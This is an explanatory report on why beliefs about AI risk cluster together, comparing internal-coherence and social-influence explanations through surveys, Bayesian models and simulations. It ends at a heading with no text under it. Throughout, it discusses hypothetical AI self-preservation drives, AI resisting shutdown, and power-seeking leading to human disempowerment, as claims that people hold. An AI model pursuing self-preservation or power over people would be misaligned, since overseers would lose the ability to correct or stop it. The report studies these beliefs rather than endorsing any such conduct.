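# Social influence and internal coherence as sources of bundled beliefs about AI risk

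## The two explanations and the AI risk beliefs they are meant to explain

Arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe involve several separate questions. Will future AI systems have goals of their own, or remain tools? Could people simply switch off a system that misbehaves? Do warnings of catastrophe overstate the danger? How fast should companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across many kinds of task? People could combine their answers in many ways, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the answers tend to come in two sets. People who expect AI to have its own goals tend to doubt that it could simply be switched off, take the warnings seriously and prefer slower development, while those who expect AI to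 remain a tool tend to give the opposite answers.

A bundle is a set of separate beliefs that tend to go together across people. There are two competing explanations for why beliefs about AI risk form a bundle. The first is internal coherence, in which one belief gives a person logical or evidential reason for another. The second is social influence, in which people adopt the views of others they resemble or trust, and this can align even unrelated beliefs. Either process could produce issue alignment, a correlation across a population between positions on different issues. Either could also produce factionalization, the formation of groups whose members agree with each other, and disagree with other groups, on several questions.

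### Which beliefs bear on which

Two beliefs are logically linked when the truth of one determines whether the other is true. The bundled beliefs about AI risk have almost no such links. The closest case is between the claim that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives and the claim that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation. These claims contradict each other if someone eventually builds AIs that advanced.

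Most of the other links are evidential, meaning that the truth of one belief should make another more or less probable. A system with a goal has a reason to stay running, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Anyone who expects AIs to have goals therefore has some reason to doubt that switching them off will always work. Still, either belief could be true without the other. Engineers might build a goal-directed system that is indifferent to shutdown, and hospitals and power grids might come to depend so heavily on a tool with no goals that nobody dares to turn it off. An estimate of catastrophic risk depends partly on whether AIs will have goals and whether people can switch them off, and partly on other questions, such as what malicious people might do with an obedient system.

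Views on how fast to build AGI fit more loosely, because they also depend on values and on guesses about competitors. Fear of AI has even led some people to build it. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), OpenAI's backers founded it in part because they did not trust Google with the technology. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI, believing the company took the technology's potential and dangers too lightly, and co-founded Anthropic, which is now a leading developer itself.

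Whether AIs could be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare people should care about, has hardly any bearing on the other beliefs about AI risk. How hard a system is to switch off need not depend on whether it can suffer. Someone who ties welfare to having desires could see a weak link between an AI's goals and its moral status, but that link is hard to extend to the size of the catastrophic risk. In Field's survey, the belief that AIs could be moral patients barely correlated with the others.

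### Who holds them

The AI safety community consists of researchers who focus on controlling advanced AI and on catastrophic risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists robustness, alignment (roughly, getting a system to pursue what people intend) and long-term existential risk among the community's traditional subjects. Public figures who voice its worries include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award-winning computer scientists, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

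Researchers in the AI ethics community focus on bias, accountability and present harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the AI ethics and AI safety literatures and found that ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. The fields overlap on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against the caricatures that safety researchers uniformly subscribe to strong longtermism, a philosophy that gives overriding weight to the far future, and that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. The members of each field may hold less tightly bundled beliefs than these caricatures imply.

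A third group consists of machine-learning academics who are sceptical of the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed their warnings as overblown. The fourth group, the advocates of faster development or "accelerationists", includes the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. eNCA groups LeCun with the accelerationists, which shows how easily an observer can merge a view about how dangerous AI is with a view about how fast it should be developed.

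These groups do not line up on a single scale from worried to unworried. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws the main line between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who do not. That division puts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the fusion of human and machine intelligence, on the same side as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of machine intelligence.

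The ethics critics are hard to place in either of two camps. Some agree with the accelerationists that talk of extinction is a distraction, yet want companies held back for other reasons. Party politics does not divide people neatly either. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Any explanation of why these beliefs come bundled has to allow for such exceptions.

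### Reasons and trust

The case for internal coherence begins with the connected reasons people give for their views on AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract these chains of reasons from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their reconstruction, LeCun expects that an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He adds that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor keeps a decisive lead, and that countermeasures have followed every past breakthrough, and he concludes that the risks are manageable.

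Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is pessimistic about AI risk, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. A self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, and an existential failure would leave no chance to try again. He concludes that the problem is unsolvable in the long run.

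Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement to forecasts and claims about causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Such a question is a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of AI risk. In the wider existential-risk debate, the two sides also rarely disagreed about present facts.

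This is weaker evidence for internal coherence than it looks. The reasons a speaker gives on a podcast may not be the reasons that produced the opinion, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. In their collection, 76 per cent of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, and the researchers supplied those premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. That is a sensible way to reconstruct an argument, but it cannot test whether coherence formed the beliefs.

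The case for social influence is strongest when no apparent reason connects the beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, start with an example from American politics. People who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses little risk and that legal marijuana would be an unacceptable danger. A libertarian outlook might account for the first two views, but not the third. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that trust explains the combination. People cannot directly observe who is reliable, so they give more credence to those who seem to have been right about other matters. This is a fairly reasonable rule of thumb, and someone who follows it need not be conformist or lazy. By the same rule, a newcomer who finds a researcher convincing on the off switch may also adopt the researcher's view of moral patients.

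The two processes can also mix. A person may learn from friends both a set of beliefs and the arguments that connect them, and then find the arguments sound. That person cannot tell by introspection which process came first. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which argues against the expectation of superintelligence, notes that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

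### Other ways to get a bundle

Several processes can be mistaken for social influence or internal coherence. One is a common cause, meaning a single underlying belief, trait or experience that produces several beliefs at once. Temperament is an obvious candidate. Fisher and Severini cite Hinton, who attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Professional training is another candidate. An engineer who has spent ten years debugging image classifiers may come to think of AI as ordinary software, and so find it unlikely that AI would have goals, resist shutdown or cause a catastrophe.

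The camps have also proposed common causes for one another's views, usually unflattering ones. Andreessen attributes the pessimists' position to naive ideology or to the self-interest of executives who want regulation to shut out competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) is more moderate, treating financial interests and competition as only part of the explanation for the division between safety and ethics researchers.

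An underlying belief can also be a common cause, and such cases are hard to distinguish from internal coherence. Suppose someone favours strict regulation and avoids long-term career plans because they expect AGI within five years. If they revised the forecast, they would change both views, but changing their mind about careers would not affect their view of regulation, since neither view is a reason for the other. An "ideology" can be a common cause in the same way only if it is more than a list of its followers' beliefs, because, as Weatherall and O'Connor note, an ideology defined as such a list explains nothing.

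Selection is joining a group because one already holds its views, rather than acquiring them there. It goes together with homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Selection and social influence look very similar in a snapshot, since both result in colleagues who agree. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that analysts observing a network generally cannot distinguish homophily, social influence and the effects of people's own characteristics unless they make strong assumptions. A map of who works with whom in AI research will therefore not show by itself why collaborators think alike.

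Finally, survey wording and the way people answer can make beliefs look bundled or hide a real bundle. If two questions are nearly the same but worded differently, a correlation between their answers is trivial. Some respondents agree with most statements they read, which inflates the correlation between statements that favor the same side. Field mixed statements for and against AI safety, which limits this effect. Careless answers weaken correlations between beliefs that do go together.

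### Static and dynamic constraint

A distinction from an older debate about voters helps separate these possibilities. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" for whatever binds a person's ideas and attitudes together, and distinguished two kinds. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others at a given time. For instance, an American who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed federal aid to education and sharply progressive taxes. Dynamic constraint is how much a change in one opinion changes the others.

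A population can have static constraint without dynamic constraint. If everyone copied all four AI beliefs from one of two newsletters, an observer who learned a reader's view of the off switch could predict the other three beliefs perfectly. But a reader who changed her mind about the off switch might keep the other three, because she never based them on that view.

Converse thought that logic contributed least to constraint, psychology more, and social forces most. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance, but Americans who favoured more welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on cutting taxes. People do respond to logic when they notice it. In an experiment Converse describes, the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered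 the same questions a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections.

Converse included two things under social sources. One is a shared position in society, which gives people similar interests and information. He likened it to the third variable behind a spurious correlation, or what this report calls a common cause. The other is social influence proper, in which a very small number of people assemble ideas into systems and everyone else receives them in "packages" that come to seem natural wholes. Knowledge of which ideas go together spreads much more easily than knowledge of why. Most Americans of the time had absorbed the notion that communists were atheists, but Converse doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

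Ordinary voters picked up only parts of these packages, if any. In a 1956 national sample, only 2.5 per cent of people actively judged politics on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9 per cent used one loosely. One man called himself a strong socialist because socialists stood up for the working man, but then said that private business should run electric power and housing. Beliefs were much more closely linked among political elites.

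That last finding does not favour either explanation in the case of AI. Researchers who specialise in AI risk spend more time than the public thinking about how the questions connect, which should make their beliefs more coherent, as McGuire's results with students suggest. They also spend more time talking to one another, so social influence could explain the finding too.

### Five tests

The two explanations make different predictions on five points, one of which is whether only linked beliefs correlate. If internal coherence produces the bundle, correlations should be strong where one belief gives good reason for another and close to zero elsewhere. Under social influence, unlinked beliefs can correlate just as strongly if the group has a common view on them. A correlation between linked beliefs does little to distinguish the explanations, because copying can align those beliefs too. Unlinked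 beliefs, like the one about moral patients, are more informative, but a common cause could also make them correlate, and a lack of correlation might only mean that neither camp has adopted a position on them.

A second test is to change one belief and see whether others change too. Researchers give a randomly chosen group a message about a single belief and then measure spillover, the change in an untargeted belief after the message has changed the targeted one. This tests dynamic constraint. Internal coherence requires at least some spillover between linked beliefs, while someone who merely received the beliefs as a package has no reason to revise the rest. The message must bear only on the targeted belief, a condition that Coppock and Green's *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* spells out for political opinions. It also should not reveal which camp it comes from, because people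 may simply follow the camp.

Comparing separate communities can help distinguish the two explanations. People who have never influenced one another should arrive at the same combination of beliefs if good reasons hold it together, but the combination should vary from place to place if it is an accident of who trusted whom. As an example of such variation, Converse cites the Shakers, a religious sect that lived plainly and withdrew from the world much as the Amish do, but prized labour-saving inventions and built an early washing machine. In AI, it is hard to find separate communities that discuss the same questions. Safety and ethics researchers publish largely apart (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4 per cent of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field), but they mostly study different problems.

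The fourth test is whether the beliefs also go together, perhaps weakly, among members of the public who have considered the questions but have no tie to either camp. They should if the bundle rests on reasons, but not if it spreads only through the communities. A weak correlation would be ambiguous, because outsiders have had less contact with the camps and have also thought less about the subject. A strong correlation would also be ambiguous if people had already picked up the bundles from newspapers and podcasts.

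The remaining test is when people acquired the beliefs. If they held the whole bundle before they joined a community, the community did not give it to them, and selection, a common cause or their own reasoning must account for it. If they acquired it after joining, social influence becomes more likely, although new members also encounter new arguments and may accept them on their merits. The moment of joining is hard to date, because many people read a community's books and blogs for years before they meet anyone in it. A convincing study would have to ask the same people the same questions several times, starting before they had read any of that material.

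## Models in which reasoning inside one mind links the beliefs

Two people who have never met can end up with the same bundle of beliefs if they reason in the same way from the same starting point. For example, let H be the claim that advanced AI will act as an agent with its own goals, and suppose that everyone accepts the following illustrative probabilities. If H is true, AIs will develop self-preservation drives with probability 0.8, and switching off a misbehaving AI will work with probability 0.2. If H is false, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. The pattern does not depend on the exact values.

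Someone who is unsure about H should average the two cases, weighting each by how likely it seems. A person who gives H a probability of 0.9 should therefore give self-preservation drives a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a working off switch 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. For a person who gives H a probability of 0.1, the results are 0.26 and 0.83.

| Claim | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Person with P(H) = 0.9 | Person with P(H) = 0.1 |
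|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs develop self-preservation drives | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Switching off works | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| AIs are moral patients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gap between the two people on any claim equals their gap on H (0.8) multiplied by the difference H makes to that claim. For the off switch, the gap is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The last row of the table assumes that H makes no difference to whether AIs are moral patients, so the gap is zero. In a large population that agreed on these links, an observer could calculate anyone's view of the off switch exactly from their view of self-preservation, but would learn nothing about their view of whether AIs are moral patients.

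The example also shows dynamic constraint. If the person who doubts H becomes certain that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, their probability for H should rise from 0.10 to 0.31 by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Their confidence in the off switch should then fall from 0.83 to 0.68, provided the drives bear on the switch only through H.

None of this explains why the two people disagreed about H. They may have seen different evidence, or one of them may have accepted H because a trusted colleague believed it, then inferred the other beliefs from it. In the second case, social influence would explain the belief in H, and internal coherence would explain the others.

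### When an estimate is a product of premises

People often estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this for the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: people will be able to build advanced AI agents (65 per cent); they will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent); safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40 per cent); some deployed agents will seek power in very damaging ways (65 per cent); this will grow until humanity is disempowered (40 per cent); and that outcome would be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent). The product is about 5 per cent.

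Coherence ties the final estimate to every premise, so anyone who doubles one of the six probabilities and leaves the rest alone must double the product. It does not tie the premises to each other, because someone can expect advanced agents soon and still think that safe ones will be easy to build. If the six premises varied independently across people, and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, the final estimate would correlate at about 0.41 with each premise even though the premises were uncorrelated with one another. Multiplication alone may therefore explain why a survey finds estimates of catastrophe correlated with every premise, but correlations between the premises would need another explanation.

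Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises, and Carlsmith tabulated their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Two reviewers reached an overall probability of 2 per cent from nearly opposite estimates. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave only 10 per cent to the arrival of advanced agents by 2070, but 95 per cent to damaging power-seeking if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer gave 90 per cent to the first and 10 per cent to the second. When superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, later reviewed the same report, they gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had and the last three lower ones.

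Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, gave at least 75 per cent to all six premises. If many people gave consistently high or consistently low probabilities across the premises, the multiplication could not explain the pattern, but a belief that bears on several premises at once could, as H does in the worked example. For instance, someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to expect both strong incentives to build it and great difficulty in stopping it.

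In practice, even the overall estimate can differ from what its premises imply. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, was surprised that his premises implied 0.4 per cent, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain of premises might have biased the answer downwards.

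### Rational people who split into factions

The worked example produces a bundle, but it doesn't explain why people would move further apart. Freeborn (2024) asked in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* whether people could move further apart even if they were ideally rational and all saw the same evidence. Freeborn represents each person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each claim to the claims that depend on it and a table giving the probabilities. The worked example is a simple network with arrows from H to the claims about self-preservation and the off switch.

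Freeborn's simulated people all consider the same claims, linked by the same arrows and the same probabilities. They differ only in their background beliefs, the ones with no arrows leading into them. Freeborn spread these starting opinions evenly between 0 and 1, with no correlation between one background belief and another. At each of 20 steps, everyone receives the same piece of inconclusive evidence about a single claim and updates the whole network by Bayes' rule. They never talk to or judge one another. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, by contrast, the beliefs are not linked and trust alone aligns them.

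There are three possible outcomes. The population converges if people's opinions on the separate claims become more alike on average. If those opinions grow apart, the outcome depends on people's complete pictures, which include their views of which claims are likely to be true together. Freeborn calls the outcome general divergence if the complete pictures also grow apart or stay equally far apart, and factionalization if they grow closer. Both comparisons use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and increases as they become more different.

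Freeborn's first simulation had 15 people and two claims, that the air pressure is low and that it will rain. All the evidence concerned rain, but everyone became more confident of both claims, and their opinions converged. Their opinions on the two claims were perfectly correlated throughout, so beliefs can be tightly bundled without the population splitting into factions. Freeborn also notes that when each claim depends on at most one other, people's opinions on a derived claim vary no more than their opinions on the claim it comes from. If the bundle of AI beliefs had this simple form, the root belief should divide people at least as much as any belief derived from it.

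The second simulation, with 40 people, added a barometer. Everyone agrees that a good barometer will probably read low when the pressure is low, and that a bad one will probably read the opposite of the truth. Everyone also learns that the barometer reads low. People who trust it conclude that the pressure is probably low, while people who think it reads backwards conclude that the pressure is high. Beliefs about the pressure also affect trust in the barometer, so people who already thought the pressure was low trust it more, and people who thought the pressure was high trust it less. The 40 people formed two clusters, one that thought the pressure was low and trusted the barometer, and one that did neither.

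A single definite reading, with Freeborn's link probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, shows how this happens. Someone who starts at 0.6 for low pressure and 0.8 for a good barometer moves to 0.81 and 0.85. Someone who starts at 0.4 and 0.2 moves to 0.19 and 0.15. Someone with a mixed view, 0.6 and 0.2, moves towards the second cluster, to 0.35 and 0.26. As people leave the mixed positions, two initially uncorrelated beliefs become correlated. *Polarization and disagreement* describes a related result by Leah Henderson and Alexander Gebharter, in which people who start with the same opinion of a claim move apart only because they disagree about how reliable a source is.

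A prominent AI researcher can stand in for the barometer, and a public warning for the reading. The example makes the strong assumption that a bad barometer is systematically wrong. If a bad barometer were only random, the person who started at 0.4 and 0.2 would raise their estimate of low pressure slightly, to 0.48, and the person who started at 0.6 and 0.8 would go to 0.87. The gap would still widen, from 0.2 to 0.39, but both estimates would rise. A warning about AI would make a sceptic less worried only if the sceptic thought such warnings more likely when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and merely regarding the researcher as a poor judge gives no reason to think that.

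Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, had already worked out which networks allow rational people to move in opposite directions on a claim after seeing the same evidence. The evidence must bear on the claim, and people's background beliefs must affect what evidence they would expect even if they knew whether the claim was true. The barometer network meets the second condition, because someone who knew the pressure would still need an opinion about the instrument to predict its reading. Rain does not meet it, because once the pressure is known, nothing else that people disagree about affects the forecast.

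In Freeborn's third simulation, 60 agents held beliefs about whether the barometer was aneroid and whether aneroid barometers are reliable, and they split into four factions on those two questions. In the AI debate, safety researchers, ethics researchers, sceptical academics and accelerationists also do not divide neatly into two camps. Coherent reasoning can produce several factions like these, as well as the two clusters that Field found.

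General divergence never appeared, and Freeborn offers a proof that rational people should not expect it. Learning the same fact should, on average, bring their complete pictures closer together. If their opinions on the separate questions still spread out, those opinions must therefore become more correlated. Because the proof only covers what people should expect, Freeborn accepts that surprising evidence could occasionally move even the complete pictures apart.

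### Whether shared evidence removes the divide

The factions would disappear if the agents had enough of the right evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that rational people who see the same unlimited stream of evidence will come to agree in their predictions, provided that none of them has ruled out something the others consider possible. Freeborn's agents meet these requirements, except that their evidence concerns only one claim and cannot settle the rest. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) summarises a similar result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, in which agents who reason correctly from the same evidence continue to disagree.

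In the barometer example, no number of readings can distinguish low pressure and a good barometer from high pressure and a backwards one, since both lead people to expect the same readings. A second instrument could show which is true. For AI, the equivalent would be direct evidence about systems far more capable than today's. Tests of whether current models resist shutdown are available to everyone, but the camps also disagree about whether current models are a good guide to future systems.

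Evidence about how the questions are related can even push people's beliefs further apart. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) illustrates this with economic and immigration policy, and the same numbers can be applied to two claims about AI: that AIs will have goals and that the off switch will fail. Suppose a sceptic gives a probability of 3/8 to both claims being false, 1/8 to both being true and 1/4 to each of the two mixed cases, so that each claim has a probability of 3/8. A worried person gives 1/8 to both being false, 3/8 to both being true and the same 1/4 to each mixed case, so that each claim has a probability of 5/8. Both then hear an argument that convinces them that the claims are either both true or both false. They rule out the mixed cases and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The sceptic's probability for each claim falls to 1/4 and the worried person's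 rises to 3/4, although the argument contained no information about which of them was right.

Danenberg shows that, with two yes-or-no questions, shared evidence can permanently drive people apart on both essentially only if it links the questions in the direction in which they already disagree. The evidence must also leave both answers to each question open and favour neither side overall. Even then, the two people agree more than before that the mixed cases are impossible. Danenberg's model does not explain why people come to link the questions, but it suggests that a writer who persuades everyone that the AI risk beliefs form a coherent whole could widen the divide without changing anyone's mind about which side is correct.

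Real cases are harder to interpret. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, discuss the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified about her allegation of sexual assault. Before the hearing, 42 per cent of people polled were unsure whom to believe. A few days later, only 22 per cent were unsure. The share who believed Ford had risen from 32 to 45 per cent, and the share who believed Kavanaugh from 26 to 33 per cent. People with different background beliefs could have reached those positions by reasoning from the same testimony. But 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh, which would also happen if people simply followed their party.

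The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more general difficulty in *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*. A standard Bayesian's present belief must equal their best estimate of their future belief. If a student who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance expects to give it 40 per cent after two years in an AI safety group, she should already give it 40. Yet people who sort themselves into social and professional networks can often predict which way their opinions will shift as a result. Models like Freeborn's can explain why people move apart after evidence whose content they could not foresee, but not why they drift in a direction they could predict. Dorst concludes that a rational explanation of polarization has to go beyond the standard models.

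People may also respond to arguments less rationally than the models assume. Freeborn and colleagues analysed about 3,000 discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes it. Replies were more likely to earn the badge if they conceded a point or offered a compromise, and less likely if they attacked the poster's assumptions. Replies that used logic and evidence did slightly worse than others. This is only weak evidence that reasons fail to persuade, because commenters may use more evidence in the most stubborn disputes, and because the effect of each tactic in the statistical model could vary with how promising the conversation already looked.

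### When people dispute the links

In the worked example and in Freeborn's simulations, everyone agrees about how the beliefs connect. Without that agreement, the beliefs are less tightly bundled. Someone might give H a probability of 0.9 but think that engineers can build goal-directed systems that accept being switched off, and so put the probability that the switch works at 0.85 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false. This person's confidence in the switch should be about 0.86. That is slightly higher than the confidence of the sceptic in the table, who gives H only 0.1, even though both people are coherent.

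The effect on a whole population can be large. Suppose people's confidence in H is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If everyone accepts the original links, the correlation between believing H and trusting the off switch is −1. If half of them, chosen independently of their confidence in H, accept the weaker link instead, the correlation weakens to about −0.5. It stays strong only if the people who believe H also accept the stronger link, but believing H is not a reason to accept that link.

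The AI debate seems to contain many disputes of this sort. Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast interviews to find the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Causal claims made up 40.1 per cent of these roots, against the 28.6 per cent that the researchers would expect from how often the speakers made such claims. Forecasts were also overrepresented, at 25.7 per cent against an expected 10.7. One group of optimists argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution produced the drives of animals. Someone could make this objection to the link between capable AI and self-preservation while still expecting AI to become very capable.

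A causal claim on a podcast differs from a probability in a network, and the language models that sorted the claims may have drawn the categories differently from the speakers. Still, the finding counts against taking Freeborn's model as a literal description of this debate, since the model's agents share assumptions that the podcast guests dispute. More evidence may not resolve the guests' disagreement. Danenberg cites work by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, who showed that even very small uncertainty about what evidence means can leave people far apart after they have seen an unlimited amount of it.

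A network can include a disputed link, such as "systems with goals resist shutdown", as another background belief. The model then works as before, but with several background beliefs instead of one. Coherence explains what follows from each of them, but not why the same people would hold all the worrying ones. Social influence, selection or a common cause could explain that.

### Mindset as a common cause

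One proposed common cause is a general way of thinking about unfamiliar risks. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to explain why machine-learning researchers had reacted so mildly to the idea of catastrophe. In a mid-2022 survey, 48 per cent of researchers who had recently published at leading conferences gave at least a 10 per cent probability to AI having an extremely bad long-term effect, such as human extinction. Bensinger thought that few of them had worked out why things would go well, and that most assumed they would unless overwhelming evidence showed otherwise.

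Bensinger suggested four differences in mindset. First, many researchers value cautious-sounding predictions when they should be making cautious decisions. Yudkowsky, who drew this contrast, gave the example of a toll bridge, where a careful accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a careful engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross. Second, researchers tend to wait for an unmistakable alarm, which Bensinger doubts will ever come. Third, they expect AGI to resemble earlier systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and are reassured because those were harmless. Fourth, they think about extinction with detachment, as people do about distant events.

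Bensinger meant this to explain inaction, but it could also explain the bundle. Treating AGI as more of the same could be a common cause of both trust in the off switch and little desire to slow down, as an engineer's training might be. In that case, neither opinion would be a reason for the other.

In an early reply, a reader objected that Bensinger had described sceptical researchers as if they shared his picture of the world and were making poor decisions within it. The reader thought the sceptics instead distrusted abstract arguments that have little direct evidence behind them. That is a defensible view about evidence, and a Bayesian network can include it as a background belief, much like trust in the barometer. The reader's explanation is therefore one of internal coherence, whereas the habit of mind Bensinger described would be a common cause. A survey of opinions about AI could not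 distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same answers.

The reader also doubted that the survey figure meant much, because only about 17 per cent of invited researchers responded and a person who gives a number when asked may have no settled probability in mind. If many researchers have no real opinion about catastrophe, there is little for either coherence or mindset to explain in their case.

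Bensinger also did not measure the four mindsets. His explanation, like the common causes that Andreessen and Gebru proposed for their opponents' beliefs, comes from a firmly committed participant and reflects badly on the other side. People who habitually expect AI to resemble familiar software should also doubt that AIs could ever be moral patients, so sceptics about risk should tend to be sceptics about AI welfare. But in Field's survey, opinions on moral patients barely correlated with the other opinions.

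## Models in which social influence aligns unrelated beliefs

Models of social influence can align opinions on unconnected claims because people in them copy or trust those who already resemble them, whereas opinions in Freeborn's simulations align because the claims are connected.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential early model of this kind in 1997. Each agent, a simulated person or village, has a list of traits. When two neighbours meet, the chance that one copies a trait from the other equals the share of traits they already have in common.

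Suppose the traits are yes-or-no answers to two unrelated questions, and anyone can meet anyone. Two people who agree on only one question will eventually influence each other on the other, but two people who disagree on both never will. Change therefore stops only when everyone gives the same answers, or when the population consists of two groups that disagree about everything. If any disagreement lasts, a person's answer to one question predicts their answer to the other. The same is true for any number of yes-or-no questions, and which answers end up together is a matter of chance.

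### Latte liberals

In *Why do liberals drink lattes?* (2015), the sociologists DellaPosta, Shi and Macy looked for arbitrary-seeming combinations of this sort in American life. They calculated 22,572 pairwise correlations using data from 1972 to 2010 from the General Social Survey, which is nationally representative. Liberals preferred jazz, blues and reggae, while conservatives preferred gospel and country. Conservatives were more likely to think that a child could make modern art and to approve of spanking. They were also more likely to say that people trust science too much, but liberals were more likely to read horoscopes and to believe in the supernatural power of dead ancestors.

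DellaPosta and colleagues found that most of the ideological differences in lifestyle remained unexplained by common causes such as age, education or social class. They also doubted that anyone could come up with a separate explanation for each of the 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations they counted. Even where a demographic group does have a distinctive lifestyle, that link needs explaining too.

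Stories about why any one pair of views goes together are easy to invent, so they are weak evidence. A summary on The Society Pages, a sociology website, gives the example of astrology. If conservatives are more sceptical of it, one can say that they find it sacrilegious, and if they are less sceptical, that they feel less need for scientific proof. Similarly, someone who thinks AIs could be moral patients might want slower AI development, to avoid creating minds that suffer, or faster development, to create more minds that flourish.

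DellaPosta and colleagues simulated a population in which agents were more likely to interact the more they had in common (homophily) and became more alike when they interacted (social influence). Opinions with no intrinsic connection became widely aligned. When the researchers also let each agent's demographic background affect its opinions, they found that "even a vanishingly small effect" grew dramatically as similar agents reinforced one another's opinions.

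Social influence can amplify correlations between beliefs, so it is hard to tell from a strong correlation how much reason one belief gives for holding the other. Expecting AIs to have goals may give someone only a slight reason to prefer slower development, but the two views could become almost perfectly correlated in a community whose members mostly talk to each other. Internal coherence would then explain which beliefs go together, but the strength of the correlation would come from social influence.

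The simulation shows that homophily and influence could have produced the American pattern. It cannot establish that they did, because surveys like this one collect almost nothing about respondents' friends, relatives and colleagues. The result may also depend on how the agents are connected. Lee and Xu (2026), in *Use of aggregated relational data in agent-based modeling*, include the latte simulation among many that use a simplified network, in which everyone has a similar and fairly small number of contacts. Real people have hundreds of acquaintances, and a few have far more.

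Lee and Xu reran Axelrod's model with 10,000 agents who had 658 distant contacts on average, a figure from a Spanish survey. For a long time nothing changed, and then the agents converged rapidly, both with their neighbours and across the whole population. On the simplified network, the results were close to Axelrod's original finding that neighbours become alike but different regions keep different cultures. Lee and Xu did not rerun the latte simulation, so it is unclear whether the same change would remove the alignment it produced.

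### A reason behind the lattes

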